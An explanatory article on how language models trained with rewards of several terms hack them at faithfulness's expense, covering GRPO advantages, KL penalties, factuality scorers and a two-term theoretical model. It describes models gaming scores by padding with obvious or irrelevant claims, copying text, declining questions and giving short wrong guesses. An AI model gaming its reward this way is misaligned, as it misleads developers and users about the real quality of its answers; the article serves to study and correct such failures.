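# How language models exploit rewards with several terms at the expense of faithfulness

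## Rewards with several terms, and what faithfulness means

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning: the model writes responses to prompts, a procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more probable. The model being trained is called the policy when it is treated as a rule that gives every possible response a probability. The reward is often the sum of several scores, or reward terms, such as one for a correct answer, one for the right format and one for brevity. Training can then raise the total through whichever term is easiest to increase, while the answers become less consistent with the documents the user supplied, with the facts, or with whatever actually determined them.

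### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had labelers pick the best of four responses and fitted a reward model to the picks. They used 5,000 comparisons for continuing a passage in a given style and 60,000 for summarization. OpenAI's later work on its InstructGPT models, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and then split every ranking into pairs. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the reward model $r$ learns by minimizing

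$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 1 between two rewards therefore amounts to a prediction that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. The reward is an estimate of approval, and a rough one, since the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

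Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In the simplest version, given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a response earns 1 if its answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's report on its reasoning model, describes such checks for mathematics, where the model must put its final answer in a box, and for code, where a program must pass test cases. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them prone to exploitation in large training runs.

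A rule-based check is harder to exploit on the thing it checks, but it checks very little. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF and RLVR both reduce a goal with many parts to one number, and that each loses different parts. A reward model can learn to treat an authoritative tone or neat formatting as a sign of quality, because responses with those features tended to win approval. An answer check ignores how the model reached the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats RLHF and RLVR as one formal problem and finds that they differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the algorithm. So there is no strong reason to expect a failure seen under one scheme to be limited to it.

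### Why developers add terms

The reward for DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, already had two terms, accuracy and format, with equal weight. The format term rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags, so that people and programs could find it. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 the company added a language-consistency term, equal to the proportion of words in the target language.

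Developers generally seem to add terms to a reward when one term doesn't cover everything they want. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) lists format, length and style scores used alongside correctness checks, and running time used alongside unit tests for programs. If the reward for answers drawn from documents only measures whether the documents support each statement, a model can get full marks with one safe sentence, so a developer who wants fuller answers has to reward detail too. If readers need to check the answer, the developer also rewards citations.

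The primary term is the score for the main goal, such as correctness, and an auxiliary term is a score for a further property, such as brevity. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines these terms into one number, most often a weighted sum. The rule matters because the training algorithm receives only the combined score.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Many of the experiments on this subject use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that network by comparing responses to the same prompt with each other:

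1. The current policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*).
2. The reward function scores each response, giving $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each response, the weight with which it will reinforce that response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. The update makes the words of responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing these probabilities.
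5. The updated policy writes new groups, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a math problem. Response A is correct but long, B and C are short wrong guesses, and D is wrong and long. The table shows each response's advantage, first when the reward is 1 for correctness alone, and then when the reward also adds 1 for brevity.

| Response | Correct | Short | Reward: correctness | Advantage | Reward: correctness + brevity | Advantage |
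|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | no | yes | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | no | yes | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | no | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |

In the correctness column the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73. Adding brevity raises the mean to 0.75 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Two wrong guesses are now reinforced exactly as much as the right answer, even though both scores measured what they were supposed to measure. A response that was both right and short would have earned 2, more than any of the others. The problem arises when the policy rarely writes such a response. Li and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that training then ends up favouring the easier term.

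Advantages are relative, so a reward term affects them only if its value differs within the group. If all the responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out. The effect is worse with several terms, because on a problem so hard that all four responses are wrong, the correctness term cancels out and the advantages depend only on brevity. Lowering the weight on brevity doesn't help in such a group. If two of the four responses are short and the reward for brevity is 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the short responses get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the reward for brevity were 1.

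Dividing by the standard deviation also gives lopsided groups larger advantages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this for questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. If only one of sixteen answers is right, it gets an advantage of about 3.9, whereas each right answer gets 1 when half are right. A variant called Dr.GRPO omits the division.

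### The KL penalty

Most recipes also charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the responses the policy now writes, the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the charge from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

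with $\pi$ the policy, $\rho$ the starting model and $\beta$ the price. A response that has gone from a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 is a hundred times more probable, and the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6. At $\beta = 0.1$ the charge is 0.46, a serious deduction from a reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.001$ it is less than 0.005.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep responses varied, coherent and on topic, and to keep the policy producing the kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are still valid. The InstructGPT team also used it to limit over-optimization of the reward model. DeepSeek defined GRPO with the penalty in the training objective instead of the reward, so that it doesn't affect the advantages.

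The KL penalty may do little to restrain models in current practice. DeepSeek set its coefficient to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and to 0.001 for R1, where it also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves the penalty out. The penalty also doesn't distinguish real improvements from tricks that exploit the reward, and if the starting model already used a trick fairly often, using it every time adds only a small penalty.

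### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking, informally, is raising the reward that the training measures while the goal behind it gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under one reward function, the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ what it earns under another, the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

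$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, the proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 each, but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The two rewards rank these plans in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is safe in this small world, because no plan that the proxy ranks higher has a lower true reward. Leaving rooms out of the proxy does no harm here as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single included room.

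Skalse and colleagues show that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant. Taken literally, this means nearly every reward anyone would use is hackable. The definition therefore describes hacking well but is a poor predictor of when it will happen, because a bad pair of policies can exist without training ever moving from one to the other.

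*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition of hacking, relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This definition is closer to what an experimenter can observe by measuring a model before and after training. DeepSeek observed something similar when training with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward rose while the policy's results on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell.

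Nobody can write down the true reward for a language model, so experimenters substitute human judgment, a benchmark, or a held-out judge (an evaluator that had no part in the training reward). Any finding of reward hacking is therefore only as reliable as that substitute.

### Three senses of faithfulness

Writers use "faithful" for at least three properties, and an answer can have one without the others.

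Source faithfulness is the degree to which the documents supplied with a question support the statements in the answer. Suppose a model is given only a leaflet that says a museum closes at five, and it answers that the museum closes at five, but at six on Saturdays. The leaflet doesn't support the Saturday closing time, so that part of the answer is unfaithful even if it is correct.

Factuality is the degree to which the statements are true, whatever the documents contain. If the leaflet lists a closing time of five but the museum now closes at four, the answer "five" is faithful to the leaflet but false.

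Reasoning faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer. Suppose a visitor asks a model whether there is time for a two-hour tour after arriving at half past three, and adds, "I assume not." If the model answers no because of that remark but presents a calculation from the opening hours as the reason, its reasoning is unfaithful, even if the answer and the arithmetic are correct.

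The InstructGPT team made a related distinction between truthfulness and honesty. They measured truthfulness by counting made-up information in closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a supplied text, and by using TruthfulQA, a set of questions about the world. They did not measure honesty, because that requires comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and they saw no way to infer a model's beliefs. Reasoning faithfulness is hard to measure for much the same reason. A reader can check an answer against its source, but has no similar record of what determined the answer.

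### Three ways for the reward to go wrong

When a policy earns more reward but becomes less faithful, the cause may be a single term, the way the terms combine, or something the reward leaves out.

Mis-scoring means that a term measures something other than the property it stands for, as when a reward model scores a confident tone as accuracy. DeepSeek tried to prevent one such error by training its helpfulness model on pairs whose preferred and rejected responses were similar in length, so that it wouldn't learn to reward length.

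A combined reward can fail even when each of its terms is accurate. In an example from Li and colleagues, a small model trained on correctness alone solved a problem about remainders in 205 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). After training on correctness plus a bonus for staying under 200 tokens, it gave an eight-token answer, which was wrong. The bonus had measured length accurately. Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, the sum is itself a proxy that scores the wrong thing, but it needs a different repair from a faulty term. Improving the brevity score would achieve nothing here, while a different rule for combining the terms might help.

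Omission means that no term in the reward concerns faithfulness. R1-Zero's reward, for instance, placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues observe that a check on the final answer gives the same score to a careful deduction and a lucky guess with an invented justification. Such a reward doesn't penalize invented justifications, though training on it won't necessarily produce them.

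Comparing each term with an independent measure of the same property helps to tell these failures apart. If a term is mis-scored, the two diverge. For example, the "accuracy" score rises but people who check the facts find no improvement. If the terms are badly combined, the auxiliary term and its independent measure both rise while the primary term falls. If the reward omits a property, every term may rise because of real improvement, and only a measurement from outside the reward shows the loss in the omitted property.

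Real cases can be harder to classify. Ziegler and colleagues told their labelers to penalize inaccuracy in summaries, but not copying. The trained models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the article, and labelers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. Perhaps copying was an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions left out everything else that makes a good summary. Or perhaps, as the researchers also suggested, some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, which would be mis-scoring. Training here favoured faithfulness to the source over other qualities.

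### Exploitation and chosen trade-offs

A lower score on one measure doesn't by itself show that anything went wrong. When DeepSeek tested its language-consistency term on a smaller model, the term kept the language stable, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted this trade-off because people find reasoning in one language easier to read. No one wanted higher scores from the helpfulness reward model in exchange for worse programs, however, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

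Li and colleagues give an exact condition for reward hacking in a simplified case. Suppose the designer's true values are $w_P$ for correctness and a smaller $w_A$ for brevity, and $\rho$ is the chance that a real attempt at the problem succeeds when it doesn't also earn the brevity reward. A policy that settles on short guesses is then hacking the reward exactly when $\rho\, w_P > w_A$. If $w_P = 0.9$, $w_A = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the designer gives up 0.45 to gain 0.1, so the policy is hacking the reward. If $\rho = 0.05$, a real attempt is worth only 0.045, so the short guess is better by the designer's own values.

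The same question comes up constantly with answers drawn from documents. Suppose training cuts an answer from twenty statements, fourteen of them supported, to eight, all supported. For a leaflet about drug doses, the developer may have wanted that exchange of detail for precision. If training continues until the answer is "The document discusses the drug," precision is still perfect, but nobody would have agreed to the exchange. Both outcomes lie on the same curve, and we can't tell from the scores alone where along it the developer meant to stop.

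Stating priorities in advance helps, but developers may still have more than one set. The InstructGPT team asked labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, saying these were what it really cared about. A model that gave up some truthfulness for helpfulness would have followed the priorities used for the training data but failed by the standard of the evaluation.

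## How faithfulness and factuality are scored

Most evaluators score an answer by splitting it into small pieces, checking each piece against some text, and reporting the share that passes. Experiments on reward hacking use these scores as measurements, and developers use them as reward terms, so a flaw in a score can distort both the training and the evaluation of its effects. Reasoning faithfulness needs a different test, such as planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

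### Long answers from memory

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so one verdict on the whole is not much use. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, found that even single sentences are often mixed. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported ones. Their method, FActScore, therefore works on smaller units:

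1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each a short statement with one piece of information.
2. A retriever looks for relevant passages in a chosen source, which was Wikipedia in their tests.
3. A second model judges whether the passages support the claim.
4. The score is the share of claims that pass, averaged over all the answers.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that the judge doesn't have to decide what counts as partial support because the unit is small. The formula assumes that support is never debatable, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. Min and colleagues chose biographies because biographies roughly meet the first two conditions. The score measures support by Wikipedia, so it estimates factuality only as far as Wikipedia is correct and complete.

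The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google instead, so it can check answers on many more topics. FActScore can check a claim like "he won the award" because it compares each biography with one known article, but a Google search for that claim has to include the person's name. SAFE has a model rewrite vague claims and then discard any it considers irrelevant to the question.

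Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both methods extract everything, including opinions and examples that no source could verify. SAFE also split sentences too finely. From a sentence about Longwood House, it extracted separate claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A correct sentence like this counts as four supported claims, though it states little more than one fact. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE on five texts, its relevance filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

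VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe one event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extracting model sees each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can fill in names without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and gives a judge model up to ten results. The judge labels the claim "supported" or "unsupported", and "unsupported" covers claims that the results contradict as well as claims that they neither support nor contradict. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

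### Precision, recall and the budget K

An answer's precision is $P = S/T$, where $T$ is the number of claims it makes and $S$ is the number that the evidence supports. FActScore measures only precision, so it doesn't penalize a model for writing very little, as Min and colleagues acknowledged. They also found that claims late in a biography are less accurate than early ones, so a model could raise its precision by stopping sooner.

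A measure of recall would show how much of the relevant information the answer contains, but for open questions nobody has the full list. SAFE uses a stand-in, which VeriScore adopted. The evaluator sets a budget of $K$ supported claims, and an answer that reaches it gets full recall:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

The last quantity, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the other two, and it is zero if no claim has support. The table shows the calculation for some answers with $K = 20$.

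| Answer | S | T | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, 15 supported | 15 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus 10 true but irrelevant claims | 25 | 30 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| A single true claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10 claims, all supported | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 40 claims, half of them supported | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The budget stops a model from scoring well with one safe sentence, but padding an answer with irrelevant facts still raises the score a great deal. A short answer with no errors also gets the same score as a long one with twenty errors.

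The formula also rewards guessing. While $S$ is no larger than $K$, it simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$. Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At an F1@K of 0.75, for example, a guess with a 40% chance of being supported raises the expected score. Once $S$ reaches $K$, an extra claim helps only if it is, roughly, more likely to be supported than the average claim so far.

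The choice of $K$ is a matter of judgment. For each kind of question, Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims the tested models produced, which was 32 for a set of detailed factual questions and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. (*Only Say What You Know* describes it as the median number of *supported* claims, which would usually be lower.) The choice can change scores a lot. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 in SAFE's tests with $K = 64$, but 66.4 with $K = 178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 at $K = 64$.

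The length of an answer can affect its score as much as its accuracy does. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5. One wrote about 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0 on average, while the other wrote fewer than 9 and scored 43.5. They attribute the gap to the shorter answers and say it is debatable whether longer answers should always score higher.

### Answers from supplied documents

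When the documents come with the question, the evaluator already has the evidence and can use a checker, a model that estimates whether a text supports a sentence. Many checkers build on entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is true.

*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how one such checker, AlignScore, works. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, and a small language model rates every sentence against every chunk. The answer's score is the average of each sentence's highest rating. Because each rating is based on a single chunk, a sentence that correctly combines facts from distant parts of the source may score badly.

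*MiniCheck* (2024) trains a small checker on realistic factual errors generated by GPT-4, teaching it to test each fact in a claim and to recognize information drawn from several sentences. The checker has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy on a benchmark pooled from earlier datasets. It costs about a four-hundredth as much to run, which makes it cheap enough to check every response during a language model's training.

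Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, give the usual form of a reward based on a checker. If $g(y_s, D)$ is the checker's probability that documents $D$ support sentence $y_s$, and $\kappa$ is a threshold, then an answer of $n$ sentences earns

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(y_s, D) \ge \kappa\big],$$

which is simply the share of sentences that pass. This is a precision score again, with sentences in place of claims. The answer that the museum closes at five, but at six on Saturdays, should fail outright as a sentence, whereas a claim-based score would give it half marks.

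Citations need to be scored separately because the passage a model cites may not support a statement even when another available passage does. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Suppose an answer makes four statements. The first cites one passage that supports it, the second cites three passages of which only one supports it, the third cites one unhelpful passage, and the fourth cites nothing. Recall is 2 out of 4 and precision is 2 out of 5. Citing every passage for every statement would raise recall but lower precision, while an answer with a single well-cited statement would get full marks on both.

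Counting citations would be a poor substitute for checking whether sentences are supported. Min and colleagues found that in biographies by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, 36.0% of supported sentences had citations, compared with 37.6% of unsupported ones.

### Short answers and abstentions

For a question with one short answer, such as a date, a judge model compares the response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy over all questions treats "not attempted" the same as "incorrect". If accuracy is calculated only over attempted questions, a model can score 100% by answering one question correctly and declining the rest.

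Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, report results for a Llama model on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Before training with a factuality method called FLAME, the model answered 188 questions and got 34 right. After training, it answered 149 and got 32 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but its accuracy on all 1,000 questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

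The rise is partly real. Declining questions at random would leave accuracy on attempted questions about the same, whereas this model gave 37 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right ones, which many users would welcome. But someone who saw only the higher figure might think the model had learned more facts.

Amatya and colleagues also report a harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which errs in the opposite direction. It hardly changed for the FLAME model (0.057 before training and 0.056 after), while another trained model in the same test reached 0.066 with 52 right answers and 534 wrong ones. The formula has the same form as F1@K, and when scores are this low, almost any guess raises the expected score.

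Abstentions matter for long answers too, because FActScore averages only over the prompts a model responds to. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT 42.5%, but ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%. Counting declined prompts as zero would lower the scores to 50.0% and 42.3%, and halve ChatGPT's lead.

### How well the scorers agree with people

Min and colleagues had three chatbots each write biographies of 183 people, then had freelancers split the biographies into claims and check them. On the tenth of the data that two freelancers labeled, the two agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. The best automatic version of FActScore came within 2 percentage points of the human score for every chatbot.

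It was not the same version each time, though. The combination that missed ChatGPT's score by 0.4 points missed PerplexityAI's by 9.9. Totals could also be close even when individual verdicts were poor. As a judge, ChatGPT was more reliable on single claims than a smaller model with an added probability test, but most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported claims, which made the totals too high. The smaller model's errors ran in both directions and largely cancelled out.

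Song and colleagues validated two steps of VeriScore separately. For extraction, three annotators compared its claim lists with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the annotators were looking for lists without unverifiable content and SAFE's relevance filter was left out.

For the judging step, three annotators labeled 320 claims against search results, and all three agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they had in common. The best small judge model that Song and colleagues trained reached an F1 of 0.841 against the human labels. The search results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. An "unsupported" claim is therefore usually one that ten search snippets neither confirmed nor contradicted. Song and colleagues checked 15 of the inconclusive claims against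 full web pages, which confirmed only one.

While checking whether published gains in factuality hold up, Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore on 300 claims. It agreed with the consensus of two annotators 84% of the time (a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the annotators agreed with each other 78% of the time. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. So its precision figures are probably too low, and a true claim that is hard to find online may well count against a model.

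The choice of evidence can affect scores more than the choice of judge. *FactAlign* (2024) reran SAFE with Wikipedia in place of Google and found that the number of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with the original, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the subject's own Wikipedia article, and precision fell by about twenty points for models that write long answers. These results are compatible because a correlation can stay high while every score drops, and a single article contains much less than all of Wikipedia. But changing the evidence also changed the ranking of the models, which is more worrying than a uniform drop.

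Even short-answer grading depends on the judge. When Amatya and colleagues regraded answers to TruthfulQA with a different model, up to a third of the labels changed.

### Obvious claims inflate precision

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could repeat that he is a human ten times and get perfect precision. They fine-tuned models on two kinds of bad biography, one full of obvious statements and the other repetitive. An ordinary Mistral-7B model scored 54.0% on FActScore, compared with 83.0% for the version trained to state the obvious and 78.0% for the repetitive version. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% after learning to state the obvious. The same trick raised Mistral's score on SAFE from 61.7% to 84.8%.

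Their remedy, also called CORE, filters the claims before the judge sees them. Each claim gets a weight of $-\log p$, where $p$ is its estimated probability given only facts that hold for practically any subject, such as being a person, so a claim with $p = 0.99$ weighs 0.01 and one with $p = 0.01$ weighs 4.6. CORE then picks the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another, and drops any claim that follows from those near-universal facts alone. On the remaining claims, the ordinary Mistral model scored 49.6%, the version that stated the obvious 36.2%, the repetitive version 21.9%, and GPT-2 less than 1%.

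Jiang and colleagues also falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies, then padded the texts with obvious sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never with the CORE filter. However, the filter also lowered the ordinary model's SAFE score on medical questions, from 83.4% to 71.3%.

Scores for answers based on documents have the same weakness. Pham and colleagues call a sentence vacuous if the checker accepts it when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. On one set of questions, about a fifth of the sentences from Qwen3.5-9B were vacuous before the model was trained on any faithfulness score.

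Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained their models to write bad text. This showed that such text scores well, but not that training on the score would produce it.

### Copied text scores higher

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, studied systems that write headlines for news articles. They split the training examples into quarters by how many of the headline's words came from the article, trained one model on each quarter, and had three people judge each model's output for 200 articles.

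| Training examples | Words taken from the article | Judged faithful by people |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Three automatic metrics, like the human raters, gave higher scores to models that copied more. Much of the difference in scores therefore reflects a real difference in faithfulness, because a model that copies has fewer chances to get something wrong. *FEQA* (2020) had already found that errors become more frequent as models reword and combine more of the source.

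Ladhak and colleagues therefore proposed comparing a system with what copying alone would achieve. A model trained on all the data scored 83.3% for faithfulness. A published technique for improving faithfulness raised this to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of copied words to 79.6%. A straight line between the last two rows of the table gives about 87.8% at that level of copying, so the technique did no better than extra copying would have. They also built a system that improved on this trade-off by generating several headlines and keeping the least copied one that a checker accepted. It reached 84.2% with 64.6% of its words copied, which is slightly above the line.

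Newer models show the same pattern. In human labels of answers from documents, which Pham and colleagues reanalyzed, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves lacked support, against 1.9% of those they copied. The checker used for the reward, and two others, found a gap as well. If $s_a$ and $s_c$ are the shares of self-written and copied sentences that pass, and $\rho$ is the share of sentences that are copied, the score is

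$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

With the human figures, increasing the share of copied sentences from 20% to 80% would raise the score from about 0.90 to 0.96, even though the sentences the model wrote itself would be no more reliable.

Even a perfect checker would give higher scores to copied text and obvious claims, because copied text is faithful to its source and obvious claims are true. The problem is what the score omits, so a more accurate checker wouldn't be enough to solve it.

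### When the score becomes a reward

Some flaws that matter in a benchmark matter less in training. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so a scorer that rates every response ten points too low does no harm. Random errors mostly slow learning down. Amatya and colleagues found that two VeriScore runs on the same response produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. This inconsistency makes it harder to compare two models, but it doesn't push the policy in any particular direction.

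Scoring flaws matter more when they are tied to something the policy controls, such as length, padding, copying or how often it declines. Ordinary models rarely repeat "Joe Biden is a human" ten times, so the problem may never show up in a benchmark. But even a rare trick can spread during training, and GPT-2's result suggests that a model needs very little ability to benefit from one. Pham and colleagues found that training on a faithfulness score increased copying.

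Irrelevance is probably the hardest of these to control with claim-based scores. In an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Those facts are neither obvious nor repetitive, so a filter for informative claims would keep them unless it also tested for relevance.

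Accuracy on single responses also matters more in training. A scorer can rank models well if its mistakes cancel out over 183 biographies, but they don't cancel out in training, where overrated responses are reinforced and underrated ones are discouraged. Wrongly accepted claims are more dangerous than wrongly rejected ones because they can reward the policy for inventing things. VeriScore's low rate of wrong acceptances is reassuring, although it might not stay low during long training against the same judge. VeriScore's many wrong rejections could teach a policy to stick to facts that are easy to find online.

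Speed also limits the choice of scorer. Chen and colleagues report that the original VeriScore took about two minutes per response, and that running its steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes another attempt to speed up VeriScore.

Scoring the trained model with a checker that was not used in training guards against errors specific to the training checker, but not against weaknesses the two checkers share. If both favour copied text, a model that learns to copy will score higher on both. To detect this, evaluators need to count copied words, supported claims and abstentions separately, and test whether the answer addresses the question.

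## Mathematical models of combined rewards, and the runs that test them

In the earlier example of four responses to a math problem, a brevity score made wrong guesses as attractive as the right answer. That example covered only one group of responses, and training might still recover over many steps. Li and colleagues studied what happens in the long run, first with a small mathematical model and then by training language models on pairs of rewards.

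### A model with two terms

The model has one prompt and two reward terms, a primary term $R_P$ and an auxiliary term $R_A$, each worth 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions, one of which earns nothing. The other two depend on two numbers, $\eta$ and $\rho$:

- The auxiliary-favouring action always earns $R_A$, and with probability $\eta$ it earns $R_P$ as well.
- The primary-favouring action earns both terms with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns $R_P$ alone with probability $\rho$, and nothing with probability $1-\rho$.

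If the terms are correctness and brevity, the first action is a short guess and the second is a full attempt at the problem. The compatibility $\eta$ is the chance that one response satisfies both terms, and the primary success rate $\rho$ is the chance that a full attempt works when it isn't also short.

Take $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. A full attempt is then correct with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.91$.

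| Action | Chance of being correct | Chance of being short | Expected sum | Expected value at weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short guess | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Full attempt | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The guess has the higher expected sum, although it is right only 10% of the time. The difference is always $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$, the chance that a full attempt earns nothing, which is 0.09 here.

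The theorem covers any symmetric aggregation rule, meaning one that gives the same combined reward if the two terms swap values. It also requires that the combined reward be higher for earning one term than for earning neither, and at least as high for earning both as for earning one. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO then drives the probability of the short guess to 1, whatever the policy's starting probabilities.

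The proof compares the guess and the attempt case by case. The two actions are equally likely to earn both reward terms. In the remaining cases, the guess always earns one term, while the attempt earns one only with probability $\rho$. Since a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, the guess has the higher average advantage at every stage of training.

The final result is not very surprising, since an optimizer that maximized the expected sum would also choose the guess. The theorem also shows that starting with more full attempts than guesses doesn't prevent this. In one calculation, Li and colleagues started the policy at 45% full attempts and 5% guesses, with the useless action making up the rest. Full attempts became more common at first, because they beat doing nothing, and correctness improved. But after about 10,000 steps the policy guessed 99% of the time.

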